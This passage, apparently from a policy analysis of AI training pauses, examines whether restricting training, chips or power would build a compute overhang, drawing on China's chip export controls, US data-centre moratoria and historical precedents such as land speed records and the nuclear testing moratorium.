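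Every use of AI chips also stayed legal throughout. Weaker revenue expectations make all uses of a chip somewhat less attractive, while a cap on training would remove only one use. So spending could fall more or less after a cap than it did in 2026.

### Whether chips can still earn money

Income from inference is the strongest reason to expect the other inputs to keep accumulating under a cap on training. Elon Musk said in December that SpaceX wanted to rent outside chips for inference on its Grok models, so that it could use all the capacity it had not rented out at Colossus 2 for training. Under a cap, companies would instead move chips from training to inference, and they could move them back when the cap ended.

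The hardware might not be ideal for training, though. Musk also said that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast internal networks, and that prices had fallen mainly for clusters of under 5,000 chips that didn't need such networks. SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in describing a strong market. Buyers who expected to run only inference for several years would have less reason to pay for the fast links that a giant training run needs. Their chips would add fully to the number of AI agents they could run, but developers might need months of rebuilding before using the chips in one training run.

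Inference demand may depend partly on models improving. MacCarthy and Klaus think existing models are capable enough for almost all normal business uses, in which case demand could hold up well during a pause. They also report that companies are becoming more cautious about letting employees use AI without restrictions, and are moving from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones whose weights anyone can download. If competition between unchanging models drove prices down, inference might keep old chips in use without bringing in enough revenue to buy many new ones.

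If the law also banned or severely limited inference on advanced models, the reply about investment would be much stronger. Owners' chips would then age while earning little, and few lenders would finance more.

### How long building takes to stop and restart

The length of a restriction affects some inputs much more than others because inputs differ in how long they take to build and how long they last. The table shows an extreme case in which someone orders an input on the day a ban begins and the input earns nothing while the ban lasts. It uses the upper ends of Epoch AI's lead times and assumes round figures for how long each input can earn money.

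| Input | Time until ready | Earning life | Share lost to a 3-year ban | Share lost to a 10-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.5 years | 5 years | 50% | 100% |
| Data center | 2 years | 20 years | 5% | 40% |
| Large power plant | 3 years | 30 years | None | 23% |
| New chip factory | 5 years | 20 years | None | 25% |

A three-year ban causes severe losses for someone buying chips but doesn't affect someone starting a factory, provided that both are sure it will last three years. A ten-year ban hurts all the investors. The last column understates the losses because investors value early income more than late income. If they discount future income by 10% a year, the data center loses 63% of its value, the power plant 52% and the factory 45%.

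The LessWrong commenters disagreed partly because they had different pause lengths in mind. One thought a pause would deter people from entering the field only if it lasted at least five years and people worldwide expected it to continue. The same commenter expected that existing commitments would keep spending on hardware research from falling for a few years. In another exchange, the post's author asked what would happen if the pause lasted ten years. The table suggests that both had a point.

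Work already under way is harder to stop. If a company has spent $7 billion on a $10 billion data center, finishing it makes sense as long as the site will earn back the remaining $3 billion, even if nobody would start the project now. Epoch AI estimates that chip-making equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, so machines ordered just before a pause could still be arriving more than a year into it. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Many of the power plants and factory expansions completed during a three-year pause would therefore have been planned before it began.

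Restarting investment in factories and power plants also takes years to have an effect. A company that cancels a power plant in the second year of a pause won't notice the loss until the pause is over. A fall in long-term investment during a short pause would therefore do little to shrink the jump at the end, but it would slow growth in the years afterwards. Developers might make a quick jump with the inputs that had accumulated, then have to wait for new factories and power plants to be built. Chip purchases can fall within months, so investors' pessimism would reduce the overhang of a short pause mainly by reducing those purchases.

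### How well each input keeps

An input adds to an overhang only if it still works and is still available to AI developers when the restriction ends. An input may meet one condition but not the other.

Chips age faster than the other inputs. A three-year-old chip needs about 2.7 times as much power as a new one for the same work, so an owner short of power would want to replace it. But old chips keep much of their value while computing is scarce. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, and SpaceX is offering the ones that Anthropic gave up at about $5 an hour each, around half of SpaceX's new price for Blackwell chips. At that rate, an H200 rented out around the clock would earn about $44,000 a year. Chips that one lab gives up usually go to another tenant, so they remain in the world's stock even if that lab can't get them back quickly.

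Hardware survives when its owner goes bankrupt. Croucher notes that many of the companies that built networks during the telecom boom of the late 1990s failed, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used. AI chips would lose their value much faster than buried cable, so a similar slump would have to end within a few years for the chips to still be useful. The buildings and power connections would last longer.

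Memory and chip-making capacity can serve customers outside AI. *AI Stock Crash* (Petrov, 2026) reports that prices of memory and graphics cards kept rising through November 2026 while AI shares fell. This suggests that phone and computer buyers would absorb at least some of the memory that AI companies stopped ordering. A factory that switches to phone chips keeps its equipment and staff. Epoch AI notes that the share of working chips a factory produces typically rises over time, which gives a factory that has stayed busy an advantage over a new one. It could probably return to AI chips far sooner than anyone could build a new factory.

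Power plants last for decades, but they add little to the overhang if their electricity is committed to other customers. If AI companies don't take it, a utility can promise it to a steelworks or a city. If a developer gives up a grid connection, it may go to the next customer in line. Power is most likely to remain available for AI when it is generated on the developer's own site or when the developer keeps paying to reserve it.

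A site with permits costs little to hold and takes a long time to replace. Epoch AI cites an average of 4.5 years for US federal environmental reviews between 2010 and 2018, though it expected them to be less of an obstacle under the political conditions of 2025. Local opposition has since become a larger obstacle. In November 2026, according to MacCarthy and Klaus, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The owner of an approved site therefore has a good reason to keep it through a pause. But permits can expire. A US federal air permit for a large new source of pollution, such as a gas plant, normally lapses if construction doesn't start within 18 months.

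Algorithms need no maintenance, and anyone can use a published method years later. Some research would continue without the frontier labs' money. One LessWrong commenter pointed to hobbyists, who have found many ways to make models run faster on their own computers. The skill of running very large training jobs is harder to preserve, and it belongs to teams as much as to individuals. A cap would keep these teams in practice on smaller runs. A complete stop would probably break many of them up, and a lab might then have the chips, power and methods for a much larger run but nobody with recent experience managing large training runs.

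### Expectations and stockpiling

Investors have to guess how long a pause will last. If they think it has a 50% chance of ending in any given year, a data center that takes two years to build has a 75% chance of opening after the pause has ended. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 19%, and a data center meant for training looks like a poor investment.

A restriction would therefore discourage building most if everyone believed it was permanent, but that belief is hard to create because a legislature can repeal whatever it passes. If most companies stop building, capacity will also be scarcer when the restriction ends, so companies that expect repeal have more to gain by continuing to build. The shaky executive order that Karnofsky worried about might do little to discourage building.

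If the restriction has a fixed end date, companies can easily time their investments in other inputs, starting data centers two years ahead and ordering chips six months ahead. They have little reason to buy chips much earlier unless they can earn money from them in the meantime. At the trend rate of improvement, a chip bought three years early costs 3.3 times as much per unit of computing as one bought on the last day. A chip bought six months early costs only 22% more, which a lab might gladly pay to be first. Building power capacity early adds little cost beyond interest, which at 10% a year comes to a third of the original cost over three years.

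Companies can rush to act before a restriction takes effect, and what they rush to do depends on the kind of restriction. Before a ban on buying chips, a company has reason to buy more than it needs, because it can't buy them later and can probably rent out the surplus at a high price. Before a ban on new data centers, companies would start building as many as they could, especially if the law exempted projects already under way. In both cases, there could end up being more compute than there would have been without the restriction. Before a cap on training runs, companies would have less reason to hoard chips, since buying them would stay legal. Developers would instead hurry to start large runs before the deadline.

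How much of this they could do depends on how much warning they had. A bill that spends a year in Congress gives buyers time to order and receive chips, but not to build a power plant.

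## What has happened where chips or power were held back?

No government has yet paused frontier AI, but in both China and the United States, restrictions already limit some inputs while others grow. Since 2022, American export controls have kept most advanced chips out of China, where power and buildings are easier to get. In the United States, slow grid connections and local bans on data centers limit power and sites while chips keep arriving.

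In each case, whoever owns the plentiful input can store it until the shortage ends, which builds an overhang. They can also get around the restriction by obtaining the scarce input another way or by moving the plentiful one somewhere without the restriction. Such leakage makes the eventual jump smaller, but it also weakens the restriction's hold on developers in the meantime.

### Chips held back from China

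Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes a long-term but often interrupted trend towards tighter controls. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules.) The H20 and H200 in the table are Nvidia chips. Nvidia designed the H20, the weaker of the two, for the Chinese market.

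| Date | Change in the rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Chinese firms turn to smugglers and to data centers abroad |
| November 2023 | Sellers need a license to supply Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Chinese firms keep renting chips that others own |
| January to May 2025 | US issues a worldwide licensing system, then declines to enforce it | Little changes for China |
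| April to July 2025 | US stops H20 sales, then lets them resume | Beijing discourages firms from buying |
| September to November 2025 | US extends some restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, then suspends this for a year | The rule is in force for only six weeks |
| January 2026 | US starts to consider licenses for the H200 | Some chips reach China, and many more wait in Hong Kong |
| November 2026 | US requires licenses for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese firms | Shipments stop and lenders delay loans |

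The Federal Register (2025) records that the affiliates rule was suspended until November 9, 2026. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, explains that the 2023 license requirement remained in force throughout the suspension and that BIS restated it in May 2026. A Chinese company therefore could not legally get around the controls by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company.

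Meanwhile, China kept adding the inputs that American developers lack. It built more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Most of this was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated power. But even a tenth of the total would be about 20 times OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that the central government has endorsed building computing centers moderately ahead of demand, and that more than 30 cities are developing them.

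Some of these centers have stood partly empty. Chinese news outlets reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. A good part of that capacity may be of little use for frontier training, so the overhang may be smaller than it appears. According to Sinolytics, many sites in the western provinces still focus on general-purpose computing and storage. Owners might have to rebuild much of a building designed for ordinary servers before installing H200s.

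Chinese developers can also use up spare electricity by running worse chips. The Hudson Institute puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the computing power of Huawei's best, and Huawei makes up for this by linking large numbers of processors together, as Tom's Hardware describes. Doing the same work with more chips that are less efficient takes more electricity, so some of the electricity that would have gone unused until Nvidia chips arrived is already running Huawei chips.

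### How chips reached Chinese developers anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. The range is wide because most smuggling leaves no public trace, but the low end is fairly well supported, since indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

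Renting was probably the larger route by late 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese firms would have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The projection predates the November rule. An analyst at Hutong Research told Kok, Yew and Ng that overseas data centers supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms.

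Chinese buyers also turned to hardware that the rules still allowed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Using these cards for some inference would free better chips for training.

The controls remained effective despite this leakage. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total computing power, made separately by its contributors. Counting chips gave about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, and counting workloads gave about 2.8 million. The chip count explicitly includes smuggled chips and Western cloud services. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest American site, has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, so Chinese companies together have less than twice its computing power, and no single Chinese company comes close to matching it.

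### Chinese chip production

A long restriction also gives the restricted country a reason to make the missing input itself. China has tried hard to make its own chips, but its output is still small. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If a B300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad is between 2.5 and 6.5 times Huawei's estimated output for the year.

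Huawei's production of AI processors is limited by memory, according to Epoch AI. The processors need high-bandwidth memory, which American rules also restrict. Huawei has been using a stockpile of foreign memory, along with smuggled memory and slower substitutes. Even with these, Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, the figure could stay at around 1% through 2028, so up to three-quarters of Huawei's output may depend on these three sources. The stockpile is a good example of buying ahead of a rule, but it does little to create an overhang because Huawei is using it up during the restriction instead of saving it for afterwards.

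Processors are less scarce than memory. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that making Huawei's AI processors in very large numbers would take at most 20,000 a month. SMIC can use the rest for phone chips and other products, and Kok and colleagues report that the company is running at 98% of capacity (a figure that probably includes its older factories). If memory became plentiful, Huawei could outbid the buyers of those products, so China would have a modest overhang in chip-making capacity even though few machines are idle.

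Huawei will probably keep falling further behind Nvidia while the controls last. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed, very generously, that Huawei would raise production from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

### Did the loosening of January 2026 cause a jump?

In January 2026 the United States partly lifted the restriction. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licenses with case-by-case review. The conditions include independent testing of the chips in the United States and a requirement that production for China not divert factory capacity from American customers. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, links the change to a 25% tariff on the chips and to President Trump's December 2025 announcement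 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200.

By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but buyers could not satisfy both governments. Beijing had reportedly told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, while Washington required that chips for Chinese customers be used only in China. Tom's Hardware gives this conflict as the reason the chips were not running in Chinese data centers. Without such obstacles, any demand that had built up behind the controls should soon have put hundreds of thousands of chips into use there.

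AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Some chips also reached the mainland through intermediaries, and the price there of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. That price suggests the loosening did not end the shortage.

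Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Three weeks later, the company said it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

There is no sign that the loosening produced a jump in training scale. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so under the same assumptions as for Colossus 2, 10,000 of them could complete a run of roughly 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, about the size of the 2022 GPT-4 run. DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, only a month after Nvidia confirmed that it had licenses, so chips sold under the new policy can hardly have contributed to it. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s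 AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If it is true, training in China has grown on domestic hardware, independently of the loosening.

Still, this is a weak test of the overhang objection. A Chinese restriction replaced the American one before developers could use much of what the American one had held back. The objection depends on developers quickly putting accumulated inputs to use. They did not do so here, but the reason might not apply at the end of a pause.

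Releasing the Hong Kong stock of 600,000 H200s would raise China's total compute by only about 22%, but the effect on a single company could be much larger. If the ten approved firms shared the chips equally, each would get 60,000, enough for a three-month run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is six times what 10,000 chips allow, but a twenty-fifth of what Colossus 2 could do in the same time.

### The tightening of November 2026

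On November 19, a new rule on renting computing power took effect. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license to send chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American. Data centers that already served Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

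The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For 16-bit arithmetic, this is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 750 H100s. In three months, a cluster of that size could complete a training run of about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of GPT-4's. The rule combines the totals of data centers that are linked to work together. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of many separate sites, which would be fine for inference but nearly useless for a frontier training run. In practice, the rule therefore comes closer to limiting training than most export controls do.

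Suppliers reacted at once, and in one case beforehand. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November Nvidia set foreign cloud providers a threshold of 51% for the share of revenue from outside China. ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Chinese firms had anticipated some restriction, since Reuters found them scrambling for overseas capacity a week before the rule took effect.

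Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule left everyone in China with less advanced compute and would probably affect the training timelines of its next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba, whose capital spending had just risen 60% in a year, said it might scale back its long-term target for data centers. These complaints fit the other evidence that renting had been a major source of training compute, since losing a minor source wouldn't have disrupted anyone's plans. But companies have some reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule they dislike.

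The rule also disrupted financing for data centers. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report of November 25 that four loans worth $7.8 billion had been delayed, put under extra review or left short of lenders. The largest, for $6.6 billion, was for the Malaysian sites of Bridge Data Centres, whose clients include ByteDance. Bloomberg reported no cancellations. According to CFi.cn, one fund withdrew from a $300 million loan to a Thai data center, and DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-center supplier, paused its plan to list shares in the United States.

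The four loans come to about 16% of the $49 billion that lenders have provided to the region's data centers since 2023, when the market barely existed. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story from December, also reports a stalled loan facility of up to $3.1 billion for Zankore, an Indonesian company, but says that lenders are not retreating from the region. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific had raised $36.9 billion for data centers by December 2, up 45% from the year before, but nearly all of it before the rule existed. Three weeks is too short to tell a pause in lending from a lasting decline. Bankers in Singapore expected loans for chips to slow for six to twelve months.

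Analysts at S&P Global Ratings thought operators and lenders would probably stay cautious about new projects even if Washington reversed the rule the next day. Lenders who have lost a customer to a policy change may want a higher return, or an American guarantee, before they finance another building. If a restriction ends suddenly, the other inputs could therefore arrive more slowly afterward than they did before it began.

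Malaysia has the most to lose, and power is the input left unused there. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, over 12 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. That figure is the most they may draw, and many of them do ordinary cloud computing. A former manager of one project told Mustaffa that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients, because the likely profit outweighed the penalty for not using it. The manager thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might not materialize.

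If he is right, several gigawatts of reserved power could be left without chips. That power would remain available for later use as long as the operators kept paying for their reservations. Buildings that already have chips may go to other tenants instead. The 300 megawatts of capacity that needed new tenants after the rule change would run about 109,000 B300s. Those chips changed customers within weeks or were about to, and they will be in use for other work if the rule is ever lifted.

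### Power and sites held back in the United States

American developers have the opposite problem. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, so chips keep arriving whether or not there is power to run them.

Policy is one of two things holding back power and sites. In mid-July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide data center moratorium in the US by executive order. It covers new hyperscale (very large) data centers and should last a year, while the state studies their effect on energy demand and prepares to make them pay more for power or supply their own. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that 127 other American jurisdictions have similar moratoria. Most of these jurisdictions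 are presumably counties and towns, and each moratorium presumably has its own scope and end date. Voters turned down data centers in November's ballot measures, which may add to the list.

Much of the rest is ordinary shortage. A site may wait years for a grid connection or a transformer even though no one has decided to slow AI. Some projects also fail to win local support where there is no moratorium. In *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, Hsiao (2026) takes the cancellation of the Digital Gateway data center in Virginia as a sign that land, power and community support may now matter as much as chips.

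A shortage usually eases gradually as utilities connect one site after another, while a moratorium can end for a whole state on a single day. A shortage also raises prices, which brings in more supply, but a ban blocks new supply at any price.

Data Center Watch, cited by Korolov, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents or officials blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That roughly equals the total for all of 2025. The $130 billion isn't directly comparable to a year's spending of $670 billion, because a project's value covers several years of spending, a delay may last only a few months, and developers often propose more sites than they expect to build.

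### How many chips are waiting for power?

Some certainly are. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in its inventory that it couldn't plug in, because it didn't have enough buildings with power ready. There seems to be no public count for the industry, but a simple calculation gives a sense of the scale. If the stock of delivered chips grows 2.6-fold a year and each chip waits some average time before it starts work, then

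share of delivered chips that are running = 2.6^(−average wait in years)

| Average wait between delivery and use | Delivered chips not yet running | Jump if all of them could start at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 1.08× |
| 3 months | 21% | 1.3× |
| 6 months | 38% | 1.6× |
| 12 months | 62% | 2.6× |

Fast growth makes the idle share surprisingly high even for short waits, because so many of the chips are new. But a wait of about a month is probably the time it takes to install and test the racks, and more power wouldn't shorten it. Larsen and Dean's example lab has 7% of its chips idle, which would fit a wait of under a month. The average wait would have to be about nine months for power shortages to have created even a twofold overhang of uninstalled chips.

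Nine months seems implausible for the industry as a whole. The owner of a Blackwell chip that could rent for $10 an hour forgoes about $7,000 each month the chip sits in a warehouse. Buyers can usually avoid this by waiting to order chips until they know when the building will open, since chips arrive much faster than anyone can build a data center. Nadella's problem arises when the building is late, and even then he could let another company with spare power take the next delivery.

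The price of renting chips is also some evidence against large stockpiles of unused chips. Rents rose steeply for most of 2026, which gave anyone with a warehouse of new chips a strong reason to install them in another data center. But some large private stockpiles could still have existed, because owners couldn't have moved their chips if nobody had spare power.

### Other places and private power plants

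New York's moratorium probably diverts far more chips to other states than it leaves waiting to be used. The most important sites for frontier training are elsewhere, such as Abilene in Texas and Colossus 2 in Memphis, and Korolov mentions a project in Louisiana that should eventually draw 5 gigawatts. A company that can't build near Albany can order the same chips for Texas. It loses some time and perhaps pays more for land or transmission, but few chips will be waiting when New York's ban ends. Power and unused sites in the state might be available then, if their owners have kept them.

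Developers can also stay where they are and generate the missing power on site. xAI ran its first Memphis data center partly on gas turbines it installed there. New York's plan to make data centers supply their own energy would push more companies to do the same. It is unclear how many chips now run on private power. When grid connections are scarce, on-site generation increases demand for turbines, which can also run short.

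No big moratorium has ended yet, so there is no direct evidence of what happens when one does. New York's order will lapse in July 2027 if the state keeps to its schedule, but a jump in national training compute would be very surprising, since a year-long ban in one state leaves the other 49 open. A federal moratorium would be a much better test because companies would have to build abroad, and far fewer countries than states can offer gigawatts of power at short notice.

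### Leakage or storage?

Leakage has been more common than storage so far. In China's case, smuggling brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and Chinese firms were on course to rent another million by the end of 2026. The largest known store is the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. By this rough comparison, leakage is nearly three times as large as storage, or about twice as large using the low estimate for smuggling. The comparison leaves out the empty Chinese data centers, which would count as storage, but nobody knows how many of them could run a modern AI cluster.

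The cost of leaving chips idle largely explains the ratio. At SpaceX's asking price of $5 an hour for an H200, the chips held in Hong Kong could earn around $26 billion a year. Only the contradictory rules of two governments kept them there, and some still got out.

Power contracts, buildings and permits can't be moved, so they are mostly what sits idle when a restriction holds back chips, as in China and now Malaysia. Once the restriction is lifted, training compute can grow only as fast as chips arrive. When a restriction holds back power in one place, the chips go elsewhere, leaving few there to use the power when it becomes available. In both cases, the jump in training compute should be smaller than the growth of the unrestricted input would suggest.

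Both of these restrictions applied only in some places. Chinese companies could rent American chips in Malaysia because they were legal there, and American companies can leave New York. A restriction that covered every country with large data centers would close most of those routes, and more of the inputs would have to be stored. So the low rate of storage in these two cases is a poor guide to a worldwide production limit that people obeyed. It is also a poor guide to a cap on training runs, which wouldn't force owners to move their chips or leave them idle.

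## Have other technologies jumped after a restriction ended?

Nobody has yet imposed a worldwide limit on AI training and then lifted it, so the nearest evidence on what would follow comes from other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for precedents in 2023 and summarized his answer as "no" in the post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*

### How Heninger searched

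Heninger started from a scenario in which a policy stops all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and is then lifted entirely. Hardware keeps improving during the pause, so capabilities then rise rapidly until they return to their old trend. Many other technologies depend heavily on one input, as cars depend on engines and large structures depend on steel. If overhangs are common, some of these technologies should have followed a clear trend, paused, and then grown quickly back to the trend.

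Besides the right shape, he required that something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had caused the pause, and that better inputs had driven the growth after it. He looked at several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database and a set of 21 case studies by AI Impacts. The database's 135 entries mostly track a product's cost and output over time, while the case studies mostly plot record performance. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

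The capacity of optical cables best matched the pattern of a delay followed by a jump, but the delay had a technical cause. Engineers improved the cables in generations, and most new generations needed one big change. The fourth needed three changes at once, so it came late and brought an unusually large gain. Particle accelerators have a similar history, in which each design ran into diminishing returns until physicists found a better one. No law or war held back progress in either case.

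Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, could have led to a jump when it ended, because industrial methods improved a great deal during those years and producers abroad kept working. Heninger couldn't find comparable data on production costs before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

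The several hundred graphs make his "no" sound stronger than it is. A technology that nobody restricted can't show what happens when a restriction ends, and many of the graphs are presumably of that kind. One commenter similarly said that pauses of any sort have been very rare. Only a handful of cases test the idea. Even if half of all restrictions led to a jump, there would be a one-in-eight chance of seeing no jump in three cases.

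### Land speed records

The closest precedent Heninger found was the land speed record. It rose from 134 mph in 1922 to 369 mph in 1939, about 14 mph a year. Then the Second World War stopped the attempts. John Cobb raised the record to 394 mph in 1947, using the same type of engine as in 1939, and nobody went faster for almost 16 years. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In August 1963 Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at 407 mph, and by November 1965 he had reached 601.

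Drivers took 36 years to go from 200 to 400 mph, as Frankel points out in *Race to 400mph*, and then little more than two to reach 600. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts the rate of progress at 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car took the record in 1964, and at 164 mph a year from then through 1965.

Even so, the record didn't return to its old trend. A straight line through the records of 1922 and 1939 would have reached about 725 mph by November 1965. The record was about 300 mph below that line just before Breedlove's first jet run and about 125 mph below it two years later, so the jet cars closed a little under 60% of the gap. The gap then widened again, and the record had reached only 633 mph by 1983.

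There was also a formal restriction, but it had little to do with the jump. The official rules for cars required the engine to drive the wheels, so Breedlove's 1963 run didn't count at first. In December 1964 the two governing bodies agreed to recognize jet vehicles, but by then jet cars had reached 537 mph.

Heninger cautions against reading too much into this case because even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. He thinks that if the record had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and progress would have been smoother. That is plausible, but it is not very reassuring about AI, because labs that spend tens of billions of dollars a year would be very unlikely to leave a much better input unused for five years after they were allowed to use it.

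### Did he find overhangs and call them something else?

One reader wrote that all of Heninger's examples looked like good examples of overhangs, and another would have preferred a summary along the lines of "none matched, one barely". Heninger replied that his examples resemble overhangs but differ in important ways, and that he had left out the hundreds of graphs that don't resemble them at all. The readers have a point about land speed, where a better input accumulated while drivers couldn't get it, and drivers made up much of the lost ground within a few years of getting it. Their case is weaker for cables and accelerators, where the missing piece was an idea that nobody had thought of yet.

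Nuclear power is a harder case. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped to reverse the trend. People who want looser rules hope that costs could fall by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. Extending the old trend to the present would instead make reactors about a million times cheaper, and Heninger takes the modesty of the advocates' hopes as a sign that people don't expect overhangs in other fields. (He concedes that the trend would probably have ended anyway.)

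A commenter answered that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. But they expected only slow growth at first if the rules changed, because the industry lacks the workforce, mines and factories it would otherwise have had. Most of these designs therefore don't count as an overhang, because nobody could use them soon after the change. Growth would be similarly slow at first after a long ban on making chips.

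Heninger tentatively suggests that precedents are lacking because demand for the input falls, or because even a temporary ban can end the excitement that brings investors and talented people into a young field. He also thinks temporary bans rarely end cleanly. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The next year, a conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974. Heninger also cites research on narrowly decided state referendums, in which about 40% of the policies were still in force a century later.

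That figure also means that about 60% of the policies didn't last, and most of those disappeared within a few decades. More importantly, the argument is about whether a restriction will end suddenly. If bans usually gradually become permanent regulation, that would explain why precedents are rare, but it wouldn't make a jump less likely in the unusual case where a ban ends suddenly.

### Warships between the world wars

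Another commenter suggested a precedent that Heninger hadn't considered. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost entirely stopped the great powers from building new battleships until it lapsed in 1936. American designers got more performance out of each permitted ton, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually withdrew. Aircraft improved enormously while the treaty was in force, which made aircraft carriers far more useful. During the Second World War, the United States built 10 battleships and 141 aircraft carriers, most of them small. By one count, its navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

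Heninger found data on navies' total tonnage from 1865 to 2011. The data seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for any other great power. A naval-history blogger then persuaded him not to trust the data, which mix warships with supply ships and in places seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. No dataset for the period seems to be accurate even to within a factor of two, so nobody can say with confidence whether the American fleet rose above its earlier trend.

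The timing also suggests the treaty wasn't the main factor. It lapsed in 1936, but the enormous growth came after the United States entered the war in December 1941. Aircraft were improving everywhere, so if accumulated inputs had been enough to cause a jump, the treaty's other signatories should have had one too. Heninger concluded that a navy's tonnage depends mostly on the international situation, and another commenter doubted that the United States would have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945 without the war, even if there had never been a treaty.

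### The nuclear testing moratorium

A better test came a generation later. At the end of 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons. This was a use limit, because both countries could still make bombs but had agreed not to explode them. Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, writes that stockpiles kept growing while the lack of tests stifled innovation in warheads. The Soviets also used the time to prepare. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005), in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*, describe an extensive new test area that they built on those Arctic islands during the moratorium, for explosions of around 100 megatons. (One megaton is about 67 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.)

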